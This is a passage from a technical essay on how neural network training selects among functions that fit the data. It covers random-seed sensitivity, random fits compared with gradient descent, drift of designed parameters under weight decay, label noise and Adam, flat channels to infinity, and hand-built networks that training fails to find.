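Ly and Gong found the same sensitivity in larger image and text networks. In their main example, a 12-layer network learned to recognise handwritten digits from training data with half the labels corrupted. They compared pairs of starts across ten orders of magnitude in ε and measured an exponent of 0.000 ± 0.002, so greater precision did not make the final parameters more predictable. The result was the same on a processor that repeats calculations exactly, which rules out accumulated random errors as the cause. Other architectures, optimisers and datasets gave similar results, including some without corrupted labels.

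They also compared the outputs of the trained networks and again report exponents close to zero, so bringing two starts closer together does little to make the resulting functions more alike. The exponent doesn't measure how large the disagreement is, because a small disagreement that never shrinks also has an exponent of zero. The 50 ResNet-50 classifiers give some idea of its possible size, since they too differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracies on ordinary photographs were almost identical, but pairs of them disagreed, on average, on 16% of those photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

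### Whether the ambiguity matters in practice

Those who think the ambiguity is harmless can point out that most of these failures occur on unusual inputs. If a network will only receive inputs from the training source, a good score on enough held-out data is what the designer needs. Even the recurrent networks partly support this reply. Networks that Huang and colleagues trained from ten other random starts had internal activity close to the anchor's, as did those they reached by random walks. They found the most different networks only by steering towards them. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect real tasks to be structured usually, which also supports the reply.

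The spread between random seeds can also be small compared with the failure the networks share. On pixelated images, the average accuracy of the ResNet-50 classifiers fell by about 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between them was only 2.4. Choosing the best of the 50 would have recovered little of the lost accuracy.

But a shared failure can also come from ambiguity in the data. In the two-weight model, every run from (0, 0) ends at the same unintended weights. Comparing random seeds will not reveal the ambiguity if training always selects the same unintended function. D'Amour and colleagues treat their test as conservative because it can find ambiguity but can't show that there is none.

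Several of these cases do not meet the strict condition of having fewer training examples than parameters. The epidemic model has two parameters and many daily counts, and Ly and Gong's smallest network has four parameters and eight examples. The network with 12 hidden units for x² has 37 parameters, so it meets the condition when fitted to 5, 10 or 25 points but not when fitted to 150. Dolotin and Morozov plot about 150 parameter values for the determinant network, which is trained on 400 examples. ResNet-50 has more parameters than ImageNet has training photographs, but far fewer than the number of target values if each photograph counts as 1,000 values, one per class.

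These cases therefore can't show that spare parameters caused the failures, but they do show that collecting more examples than parameters doesn't reliably prevent them. Early infection counts, for example, constrain little more than one growth rate, however many there are.

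## Does the optimiser or the architecture do the selecting?

Vardi and others who credit the optimiser for good generalisation disagree with those who credit the architecture about the result of one experiment. The experiment is to draw a network's parameters at random, keep the draws that fit the training examples, and compare their performance on new inputs with that of networks fitted by gradient descent. If the random fits do just as well, good generalisation doesn't depend on the optimiser, but if they do worse, the optimiser contributes to it.

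In the two-weight model the two methods can agree exactly. Suppose the weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Keeping only the draws that lie almost exactly on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5 fixes their component along (1, 2) but not their component along the null direction (2, −1). Gradient descent from a random start does the same, because no step changes the null component. With either method, the outputs at (1, 0) average 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.89s.

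The methods differ when training starts from smaller weights than the sampler draws. Training from weights near zero always gives an output close to 1, whereas random fits with s = 10 scatter by about 9 on either side.

### Random fits on a handful of images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, ran the experiment on real networks and called the random search Guess and Check. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR10) from 2 to 32 examples. They repeatedly drew all the parameters uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network classified every training image correctly.

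Chiang and colleagues point out that the network can classify all its training images correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Yet their random fits did about as well on new images as trained networks, and much better than linear models. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that fits that generalise well take up much more of the parameter space than fits that don't, and concluded that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser.

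However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses. In slides for a talk on the paper, they acknowledge that stochastic gradient descent would do "much much better" without this restriction, because most random fits have higher losses. Their result therefore leaves out the optimiser's ability to reach low-loss fits that random search rarely finds.

For more examples and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches, such as changing one parameter at a time. The networks these searches found also generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. But each search works by improving on its last solution, so its result can depend on the path it takes and doesn't measure volume. They acknowledge that these results don't directly support their hypothesis.

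### The starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the agreement to poor training. They collected 2,000 random fits and 2,000 trained ones for LeNet on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Random fits | 82.8% |
| Training from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
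| Training from standard, smaller weights | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its outputs are large too. By the time every label is right, the loss is tiny and training almost stops. If an output exceeds the boundary value by 20, for instance, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to it is about 0.000000002. Smaller starting weights leave a larger gradient, which keeps pushing the boundary away from the examples. Random fits hardly depend on the scale, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change the labels that a ReLU network without biases assigns.

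When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from random fits that already classified all 16 training images correctly, average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. So properly initialised training would not have ended at most of those random fits.

The architecture still matters a great deal in these results. Ebtekar and colleagues argue by counting that a labelling drawn uniformly from all that fit the training images would be right on half of the new images. Drawing parameters instead of labellings raises accuracy to about 83%, and training well raises it to 96%.

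### How normalisation changes the comparison

A comparison at equal loss also depends on how one measures the loss. Rescaling a layer can lower the loss without changing any predicted label, so Chiang and colleagues first divided each layer's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares.

Peleg and Hein object that this divisor can grow with a layer's width even when the layer's effect doesn't. For example, a layer that passes on k signals unchanged has k weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so the divisor is √k. That is 2 for four units and 10 for a hundred, although neither layer stretches its input.

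They instead divided the network's output by the fastest rate at which it changed with the input, measured at the training and test images. Wider networks had better random fits at a fixed value of the earlier loss, but worse ones at a fixed value of the new loss. The average accuracy of all random fits, which needs no normalisation, hardly changed with width.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein varied LeNet's width, giving it between 269 and 43,746 parameters for digits and between 409 and 61,326 for photographs. They used up to 32 digits or 24 photographs as examples. Wider networks did better after training. Networks with randomly drawn weights that fitted the examples did about equally well at every width, except that the narrower ones improved slightly with width on photographs. The share of random draws that fitted the examples also barely changed. Two other architectures gave similar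 results, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser.

Even the narrowest network did well when trained on 400 digits, so it could represent a good classifier. With few examples, gradient descent didn't find one.

Depth had a different effect. For the digits, the shallowest network had two layers and 198 parameters, and the deepest had five layers and 4,753. Random fits did worse as the network got deeper, while trained networks did worse or stayed the same. A smaller share of random draws fitted the examples in the deeper networks. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data. They changed depth by removing the largest remaining layer each time, so depth was not the only thing that varied.

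Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, reached different conclusions about width and depth in a simpler model. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. In a rank-one matrix, for instance, all the rows are multiples of a single row. The model is a product of weight matrices, optionally with an activation function between them.

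They prove that as the width grows, random fits become no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This holds for activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), including tanh and the linear case. Suppose three entries of a 2×2 matrix are 1, 2 and 2, and the last is unknown. If the matrix has rank one, the last entry must be 4. But in a very wide product, each entry is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries behave like independent normal variables, and the three known entries contain no information about the fourth. For the two-layer linear model, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small weights does recover the matrix under suitable conditions.

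Depth helps random fits recover the target here. Multiplying many random matrices gives a product close to rank one, because each step stretches some directions more than others. Alexander and colleagues rescale each product to a fixed size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, a size of 5 would allow only 4 or −4 as the last entry, and only 4 gives rank one. They prove that for a rank-one target, linear layers and suitable measurements, the probability that a random fit misses the target is at most a constant divided by the depth.

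Their experiments agree with both theorems. With 15 measurements of a 5×5 matrix, random fits got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent did well throughout in the linear and tanh versions. But the depth theorem covers only rank-one targets, and deep random products resemble rank-one matrices. The two theorems also use different sampling distributions, because only the depth theorem rescales the product. The width theorem holds the permitted training error fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't rule out good results from much closer fits.

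### Why random search needs small training sets

If a random network matched each of n binary labels independently with probability 1/2, it would fit them all with probability 1/2ⁿ. Finding one fit would take 2ⁿ draws on average:

| Examples | Draws per fit | Time at a million draws per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 580,000 years |
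| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years |

With ten classes, the same assumption gives 10ⁿ draws. Real networks can need more or fewer draws than it predicts. In the threshold unit with inputs 0 and 1, only AND and x1 fit the three examples considered earlier, and together they take up about 6.3% of the parameter space, whereas independent guessing would fit the examples 12.5% of the time. As Peleg and Hein note, random networks often give every input the same label, which makes a small, balanced set of examples harder to fit.

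With more examples, a match between the architecture and the task can make fitting much easier than the table suggests. Peleg and Hein obtained random fits to 128 images of the digits 0 and 7, which would have been impossible by independent guessing.

The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues limits the number of draws to about 1/p, where p is the chance that one draw computes the intended function, and this limit holds for any number of correctly labelled examples. But for the earlier network with 101,000 weights, the theorem guarantees only a limit of about 10¹⁵⁶⁵ draws.

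### Estimates that avoid the search

Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training returns each function that fits the examples with how often random sampling would. Instead of waiting for randomly sampled networks to fit the examples, they estimated the sampling probabilities with a Gaussian process, which describes the functions that infinitely wide random networks compute. The two sets of probabilities correlated "remarkably well" across a range of architectures and datasets. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason why networks generalise, and that settings such as the batch size and learning rate have smaller effects. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier reported similar agreement for two variants of stochastic gradient descent on a Boolean function.

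Peleg and Hein reply that an approximation based on infinite width doesn't apply to practical networks. A high correlation can also hide a contribution from the optimiser. Suppose that random sampling returns the intended function 90% of the time, another function 9% of the time, a third 0.9%, and so on. If training returns each function with a probability proportional to the square of its probability under random sampling, the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities are perfectly correlated. But training returns the intended function 99% of the time, so it returns an unintended one only a tenth as often as random sampling does.

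Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested whether the disagreement comes from the amount of data. Their networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 parameters, each either −1 or 1, and learned to recognise ten classes of digits or clothing from 30, 300 or 600 images. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics that estimates how many parameter settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm walks randomly through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and adds a penalty to a combination after every visit so that it is less likely to return there. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the total penalty on each one shows how common that combination is.

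Among settings with perfect training accuracy, the number fell rapidly as test accuracy moved away from one value, so a random fit would almost always have a test accuracy close to that value. Gradient descent's advantage over this typical random fit generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Yang and others (not the XOR study) that used larger training sets. In many of its tests, typical fits did as well as carefully trained networks or better, although in one case their advantage disappeared in wide networks.

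This explains why small and large training sets could give opposite answers. But a shrinking gap between the two methods doesn't by itself show that the architecture is biased towards the intended function. More examples also leave fewer functions that fit the data, and the methods can't differ once only one function remains.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. They show that if a small network of width w and depth d can closely approximate the intended function, a random fit of a larger network of width W and depth D has an error of at most w·d·W·D/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. A similar guarantee holds when some training labels are wrong.

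This doesn't contradict the width result of Alexander and colleagues, because the guarantee also weakens as W grows unless n grows with it. We can conclude little from the guarantee about small networks. One example has two inputs between −1 and 1, one output, w = 3, d = D = 2, weights between −1 and 1 and an allowed output error of 0.1. Even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, its general formula for a 10% error rate requires fewer examples than parameters only once the larger network reaches about 2,000 units per layer.

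### What remains in dispute

For small image classifiers with up to about 32 examples, the evidence indicates that both the optimiser and the architecture do some of the selecting. Random fits do much better than chance, and well-initialised gradient descent does better still. The effects of width and depth on random fits vary between models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cautions that Chiang and colleagues tested only very simple tasks, and the same limitation applies to Peleg and Hein's experiments on pairs of classes.

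It is less clear what happens with hundreds of examples when the weights can take any value, or how much the result depends on the intended function. Pakman and colleagues argue that volume alone can't be the basic explanation, because which fits count as good depends on the intended function. They consider the bias towards simple functions more fundamental.

An experiment on the seven-input network of Valle Pérez and colleagues could distinguish between these possibilities, because researchers can check each fit on all 128 inputs. By their fitted curve, the 10,000th most common function appears about once in 900,000 random draws. If that were the intended function, random search would need at most about 900,000 draws on average to find a fit, even with 127 training examples.

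One could therefore compare random and trained fits at each training set size, while varying the width, depth, intended function and scale of the starting weights. If the architecture does the selecting, both methods should return the same functions about equally often, and the starting scale should hardly matter in a ReLU network. If the optimiser does, the trained functions should change with the starting scale while the random ones stay the same. Complex functions have volumes too small to find by direct search, so testing them would require a method like the Wang–Landau algorithm, adapted to continuous weights.

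## How training moves parameters away from a designed solution

Even when training starts from designed parameters that already compute the intended function, it may move them for several unrelated reasons. Most of these effects are simple enough to calculate in the two-weight model or a close variant of it.

### Starting at an exact fit

In the two-weight model, the gradient is the error e on the training example times (1, 2). At the designed weights (5, 0), e is zero, so full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, does not change the weights. The same holds for a network that fits every training example exactly, because its gradient is a sum of terms that are each multiplied by the error on one example.

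Training in small batches doesn't move the parameters away from a designed solution that fits the training data exactly, because the error on every batch is also zero. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, point out that ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also stays at an exact fit that does badly on new inputs if it starts there.

Too large a step size can move the parameters away from the designed solution. The curvature of e²/2 along (1, 2) is 5, so step sizes above 2/5 are unstable. With a step size of 0.5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, and a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ would exceed 1 after about 91 steps.

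### Weight decay

Now add weight decay of strength c, which adds (c/2)·(w1² + w2²) to the loss. We can split the designed weights into two parts:

(5, 0) = (1, 2) + (4, −2).

The first part is the minimum-norm fit and the second lies along the null direction. The training example resists any change to the first part, but it exerts no force on the second. If the steps are small and c is small, the weights after time t (the number of steps times the step size) are therefore close to

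(1, 2) + exp(−c·t)·(4, −2).

With c = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the weights are near (2.47, 1.26) after 1,000 steps and near (1.20, 1.90) after 3,000. Over those 3,000 steps, the output at (1, 0) falls from 5 to 1.2. The error on the training example never gets much above 0.01, so someone watching only the training loss would see almost no change.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a general version of this for weak weight decay. Training first behaves as if there were no penalty and approaches the set of exact fits. After a time of about 1/c, the parameters noticeably drift along that set, slowly moving in whichever direction reduces their sum of squares fastest. A designed network is already on the set, so its training starts with this slow drift.

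The order of the limits matters. The parameters stay at the design if c shrinks towards zero while the training time is fixed, but with c fixed, however small, they leave it after long enough training, unless the design already has a small norm compared with nearby exact fits.

Boursier and colleagues developed the theory to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but improves on new inputs only much later. They argue that the slow fall in the norm produces the late improvement, but stress that their theorem does not cover test loss. In the two-weight example, the same drift moves the model from a correct solution to an incorrect one. The proof assumes that the parameters stay bounded when the network is trained without the penalty, which excludes classifiers that can separate their data perfectly.

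### Sampling error

A design may be correct without being an exact fit. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 0.30, the designed model outputs 0.30, and the event occurs in 320 of 1,000 training draws. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. Moving the output from 0.30 to 0.32 reduces the total loss by

1000·[0.32·ln(0.32/0.30) + 0.68·ln(0.68/0.70)] ≈ 0.94 nats,

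where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The model is now worse. On 1,000 new draws its loss is higher than the design's by about 0.93 nats on average.

If the model computes the probability by applying a sigmoid to a single number, the gradient of the average loss with respect to that number is 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02 at the design, so gradient descent starts moving the parameters at the first step. This movement doesn't require a null direction, weight decay or noise.

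More draws make the shift smaller, but matching the observed frequency still improves the fit. With 100,000 draws, the observed frequency typically differs from 0.30 by only about 0.0014. The expected gain in total fit from matching it is still about half a nat, because a discrepancy of a given size has a larger effect on total fit when there are more draws.

Each extra probability that a network can adjust separately adds roughly another half nat. If 20 situations all have a true probability of 0.30 and the network can distinguish them, it can gain about 10 nats by giving each its own value. In the extreme case, every situation occurs once, so each observed frequency is 0 or 1. A sigmoid output can approach these values only as the parameters grow without limit, as they do in Vardi's account of the logistic loss.

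By the comparison of objectives described at the start, this is a case in which the trained parameters score better than the designer's.

### Noise in the targets

Label noise is a new random error that the training procedure adds to the targets at each step. Its average is zero, so one might expect it to make the parameters fluctuate without drifting in any particular direction.

Consider a model with output u·v·x and one training example, x = 1 with target 1. Every pair with u·v = 1 is an exact fit, and suppose that the designer chose (4, 1/4). At each step, the target is 1 plus or minus 1 with equal probability. Call the difference between the output and this noisy target r, and let η be the step size. For the loss r²/2, gradient descent makes the changes

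u → u − η·r·v,  v → v − η·r·u.

If we square both new values and subtract, the terms 2η·r·u·v cancel. What remains is

u² − v² → (u² − v²)·(1 − η²r²).

The imbalance u² − v² shrinks at every step, whatever the sign of the noise. With η = 0.01, r² is close to 1 on average, so each step multiplies the imbalance by about 0.9999. Over 50,000 steps, it falls from 15.9 to about 0.1, and the factors (u, v) move from (4, 1/4) to roughly (1, 1). The product u·v fluctuates around 1 throughout, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 at first and 0.1 at the end.

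Without noise, r is zero at an exact fit, so the imbalance would stay at 15.9. The drift is harmless in this model because the function depends only on u·v.

### Why noise leads to flatter fits

At an exact fit, the curvature of the loss across the curve u·v = 1 is u² + v². This is 16.06 at (4, 1/4) and 2 at (1, 1), so the noise has moved the parameters to the exact fit with the lowest curvature.

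The loss is like a valley whose floor is the set of exact fits. Noise repeatedly pushes the parameters a short way up the sides. At the same distance from the floor, the loss is higher where the valley is narrower, so the downhill direction points mostly back to the floor but also slightly towards the wider part. The movements across the valley cancel over time, but the small movements towards the wider part add up.

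Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, turned this into a test of whether a designed solution is stable under label noise. The test uses the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the parameters, averaged over the training examples. An exact fit is stable if and only if it is a local minimum of this average among exact fits. When the loss is half the mean squared error, the average equals the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures.

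The squared distance of the noisy parameters from the valley floor is proportional to the step size η, and each correction is multiplied by η again, so the drift along the valley is proportional to η² per step. This drift is slow: it takes on the order of 1/η² steps, while reaching the floor takes on the order of 1/η. If we halve the step size in the example above, the drift takes four times as many steps.

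Blanc and colleagues proved that the parameters leave an unstable fit, but only for a very short distance. As Damian and colleagues note, this distance is too small to affect the network's predictions. They extended the argument by repeating the local analysis from one point to the next, and showed that training approaches a point where the slope of

training loss + λ·R

is close to zero. Here λ is η times the variance of the noise, divided by the batch size. For small steps, R is a quarter of the Hessian's trace. Momentum increases λ, by a factor of ten at the common setting of 0.9.

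Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, then followed the whole path over about 1/η² steps. In the limit of small steps, label noise of variance σ² moves the parameters by

−(η²σ²/4) × (gradient of the Hessian's trace along the set of exact fits)

per step. For the model u·v, this formula gives a loss of η²σ² of the imbalance per step, which agrees with the direct calculation.

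The noise can also come from ordinary training. Blanc and colleagues observe that adding an error of plus or minus δ to each target is equivalent to training on two copies of every example with different targets, and no model can fit both copies exactly. They suggest that ordinary SGD may behave similarly on data that are hard to fit. The theory is less simple for ordinary SGD, though. Damian and colleagues construct a case where noise from small batches drives the parameters round a cycle forever, so training doesn't steadily reduce any quantity.

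### How far noise can move a function

Blanc and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 12 points in one dimension. Five random starts without label noise gave visibly different curves through the points, while ten starts with label noise gave similar and much simpler ones. In a related example, training without label noise ended with a curve of length about 5.2. With label noise, the network first nearly fit the points and then, over a much longer period, moved to a simpler curve of length about 4.3.

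They also prove that if a curve changes between bending upwards and bending downwards more often than the data require, some small change keeps the fit and lowers the average squared gradient. This is bad news for some designs. Suppose that the intended function is the distance to the nearest whole number, and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. All the targets are zero, so a flat line fits and the teeth between the points are unnecessary. The stability test then implies that label noise will start to change them. (Strictly, the test requires a smooth network, so for ReLU units this is a well-supported expectation and not a theorem.)

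Damian and colleagues measured a larger effect in ResNet18, an image classifier. They prepared two networks that classified every CIFAR10 training photograph correctly but had test accuracies of only 48% and 76%. They produced the worse one by first making it memorise random labels. They then continued training both networks with a 20% chance of flipping each label. Both moved away from their starting parameters to flatter regions of the loss. The network that started at 76% reached the test accuracy of a normally trained network, and the one that started at 48% came within one percentage point of that accuracy.

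So noise can move a large network far from an exact fit. But both networks were poor to begin with, and any general tendency towards better fits would have helped them. We can't infer from this experiment what would happen to a network that was already right.

### When the preferences conflict

In the ordinary two-weight model, label noise causes no drift. The gradient of the output is (1, 2) for all weights, so all exact fits are equally sharp. The weights jitter along (1, 2) around (5, 0), and their null component never changes. Blanc and colleagues report the same for ReLU networks with only one trainable layer.

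The result changes in the earlier model with w1 = u1·v1 and w2 = u2·v2, where the exact fits differ in curvature. For given weights, the trace of the Hessian is smallest when the two factors of each weight have equal magnitude. The trace is then 2·|w1| + 8·|w2|, and the sum of squared parameters is 2·|w1| + 2·|w2|.

| Exact fit | Sharpness | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 2) | 18 | 6 |
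| (0, 2.5) | 20 | 5 |

Noise therefore favours the design, and weight decay favours (0, 2.5), where the output at (1, 0) is zero.

Larger steps strengthen the noise's bias toward solutions with low curvature. Damian and colleagues show that a curvature of h contributes −ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) to R, which exceeds h/4 and grows without limit as h approaches 2/η. At η = 0.1, this gives 3.5 for (5, 0) and 11.5 for (1, 2), a ratio of 3.3, compared with 1.8 under h/4. The curvature at (0, 2.5) is exactly 2/η.

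If the designer sets u2 and v2 to exactly zero, weight decay alone won't move them, because their gradients are also zero. But the design is unstable. If the second weight has a tiny positive value, it grows in proportion to exp(2c·t). Starting from 0.0001, with c = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, it takes about 5,000 steps to reach 1 and then continues towards 2.5.

When both forces act, the outcome depends on their relative strength. A small second weight grows by a fraction 2c·η per step because of weight decay and shrinks by a fraction 2η²σ² because of noise. So (5, 0) is stable if

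c < η·σ²

and unstable if c is larger. With η = 0.01 and noise of variance 1, the design survives weight decay of strength 0.005 but not 0.02. Two people could train the same design on the same example and get opposite results, simply by choosing different step sizes.

Noise does not generally favour the intended weights, however. If we again record the second input in units ten times as large, the example becomes (1, 0.2) and the sharpness becomes 2·|w1| + 0.08·|w2|, which is 10 at (5, 0) and only 2 at (0, 25). Noise now favours (0, 25), which uses the wrong input, while weight decay favours the intended (5, 0).

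This conflict disappears when the inputs have equal scales and there are enough examples. Li, Wang and Arora study a model that writes each weight as u² − v², which is the product model with rotated and rescaled factors. Each example has d random inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and the intended function uses k of them. All the inputs have the same average square, so label noise moves the model towards the smallest sum of absolute weights, just as weight decay does. If the number of examples is at least a constant times k·ln d, the intended function is very likely to be the only one that minimises this sum among those that fit the examples. Training with label noise then leads to the intended function from almost any starting point.

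### The XOR design under the same tests

The designed network for |x1 − x2| does better than the two-weight design. The table compares it with the two other exact fits to the XOR corners described earlier. Each number is the smallest that rescaling the hidden units can give. The sharpness calculation sets the slope of a ReLU unit at its bend to zero, as Blanc and colleagues do.

| Network | Sum of squares | Sharpness |
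|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) − 1 | 21.0 | 8.7 |

The first network, which is the designed one, has the lowest value on both measures. This doesn't prove that it is stable, since there are infinitely many other exact fits, but neither force favors the other two networks over it. A designer can make this comparison for any particular alternative before training starts.

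Rescaling also makes the distance between parameters a poor measure of how much the function has changed. If the designer implements the same function with badly balanced weights, weight decay and noise will both change the parameters a great deal as they rebalance them, but the function may not change at all. Likewise, parameter drift measured in hand-built recurrent networks may not reflect a change in the function, and it can have several of these causes at once.

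### Adam and very small gradients

Many people train networks with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps separately. For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then changes the parameter by

−η·m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant, commonly 10⁻⁸. Suppose that the gradient has been g for a long time. Then m is g and √v is the size of g, so Adam moves the parameter by almost the full η as long as g is much larger than ε. With a gradient of 0.000001, it moves the parameter by 0.99η per step, whereas plain gradient descent would move it by 0.000001η.

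A gradient that is exactly zero still causes no movement if the averages also start at zero. But a design that is exact on paper may not be exact on a computer. If rounding leaves an error of 3 × 10⁻⁷ on an example, Adam's first steps can be about 97% of full size. A weak penalty in the loss can have a similar effect. (The variant AdamW applies weight decay separately, so it doesn't magnify the decay in this way.)

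Adam magnifies gradients most when they are small and keep the same sign. If the sign keeps changing, the positive and negative values cancel in m, the running average of the gradient, but not in v, the running average of its square, so the steps get smaller. The slow drift along the set of exact fits comes from small, consistent gradients.

Adam also moves the weights in a different direction from plain gradient descent. In the two-weight model, the second gradient is always twice the first, and dividing by √v removes that factor. Both weights then change by the same amount (ignoring ε), so w1 − w2 stays constant. Under gradient descent, 2·w1 − w2 stays constant instead. Starting from (0, 0), Adam ends near (1.67, 1.67), while gradient descent ends at (1, 2). If a disturbance shifts both weights equally from (5, 0), Adam brings them back there. With several examples, the scaling changes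 during training, and in general no such quantity stays constant.

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, extended the theory of label noise to Adam. SGD reduces the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. They prove that Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of these entries instead. In the product model with balanced factors, this sum is 2·√|w1| + 4·√|w2|:

| Exact fit | Sum for SGD | Sum for Adam |
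|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 10 | 4.5 |
| (1, 2) | 18 | 7.7 |
| (0, 2.5) | 20 | 6.3 |

Both optimisers' measures are lowest at (5, 0). But a square root rises steeply from zero, so moving an unused weight away from zero sharply increases Adam's measure. This makes (0, 2.5) a local minimum of Adam's measure too, and by this measure Adam could remain at an unintended fit that SGD with label noise would move away from.

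In experiments, Li, Wen and Lyu found that Adam needed less data than SGD to recover intended functions that use few inputs. It had no such advantage when recovering low-rank matrices with deep matrix products, probably because its measure of sharpness doesn't favour low rank. They also cite an analysis by Cattaneo and others, which found that Adam without gradient noise tends towards sharper points at the usual settings. The two results cover different conditions and lengths of training. Together they mean that one can't predict the direction of drift from the optimiser alone.

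### Channels to infinity

In all the cases so far except the logistic loss, the parameters can converge to finite values. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes paths along which two outgoing weights grow without limit while the training loss falls more and more slowly. This can happen with squared loss and ordinary regression targets.

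Take two hidden units with one input x and a smooth activation function σ. Let their incoming weights be w + ε and w − ε, where ε is now half the gap between them. Let their outgoing weights be a/(2ε) and −a/(2ε). Together they contribute

a·[σ((w + ε)·x) − σ((w − ε)·x)] / (2ε),

which is the standard numerical approximation to a derivative. As ε shrinks, the outgoing weights diverge, but the contribution approaches a·x·σ′(w·x). This is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. No finite pair of ordinary units computes it exactly. If the training data call for such a function, the loss keeps falling as the units become more alike.

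The approximation error and the remaining possible reduction in loss are both proportional to ε². Martinelli and colleagues calculate that the slope of the loss with respect to the outgoing weights is proportional to ε³, so it becomes 1,000 times smaller each time these weights grow tenfold. If training follows the slope continuously, the weights grow like the fourth root of training time, and each tenfold increase takes 10,000 times as long as the one before. In their runs, 1/ε never exceeded a few hundred.

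These channels are common in small networks. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from random starts on several kinds of regression task and found a substantial share in channels on every dataset. Channels were more common with rougher target functions. Networks in channels reached final training losses similar to those of networks that settled at finite parameters.

The smallest example has two hidden units and four parameters, and its best fit lies at infinity. SGD and Adam both reached the entrance to the channel that leads there and then got stuck. One reason is that the slope is tiny. Another may be sharpness, because the channel narrows as the weights grow and noise pushes the parameters towards wider regions. A small amount of weight decay also keeps the parameters from reaching the end.

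A design that fits its examples exactly, with squared loss and no noise, can't enter a channel because its loss is already zero. A design could enter one if it only approximates its targets, or if training can lower its loss by fitting sampling error. All 4,420 networks started at random, so we can't tell from these experiments how often a designed network would enter a channel. Martinelli and colleagues also leave open whether ReLU networks have channels. In networks with smooth units, the sign of a channel is a pair of nearly identical hidden units with large outgoing weights of opposite sign. Such a network can seem to have settled at a flat minimum while its loss is still falling too slowly to notice.

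## Experiments with hand-built networks that are known to be correct

Researchers have compared the training objective at designed and trained parameters for several small networks. This comparison can show whether a failure comes from the search or the objective.

### A sawtooth that training did not find

In *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, Gamst and Walker (2017) built a 136-parameter ReLU network with one input, one output and five hidden layers of five units each. In each hidden layer, two units help produce a sawtooth and the other three carry a smoother curve made of a few straight pieces. The output unit adds the two.

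A deep network needs few units to produce a sawtooth because each layer can fold the previous layer's output. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it to its own output gives two teeth, and applying it again gives four. Each application doubles the number of straight pieces, so five layers of two units can produce 2⁵ = 32 pieces.

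The training set had 320 points, ten for each of the 32 pieces. Gamst and Walker trained 320,000 networks of the same shape from random starts. Half used gradient descent with momentum and half used Adadelta, an optimiser that, like Adam, scales each parameter's steps separately. Every run took 50,000 steps and used all the points at each step. None of them found the designed function. A typical run reproduced the smoother curve without the sawtooth, with a mean squared error of about 0.0045, or an error of about 0.07 at a typical point. The best Adadelta runs came closer to the designed function than the best gradient-descent runs did.

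The loss is zero at the designed parameters and positive at the trained ones, so an exact fit existed and training failed to find it. Ambiguity in the data can't explain this, because the trained networks didn't fit the data and there were more than twice as many points as parameters. Gamst and Walker report that the results stopped changing once each straight piece had two or three points, or 64 to 96 in total, so the ratio of points to parameters hardly mattered.

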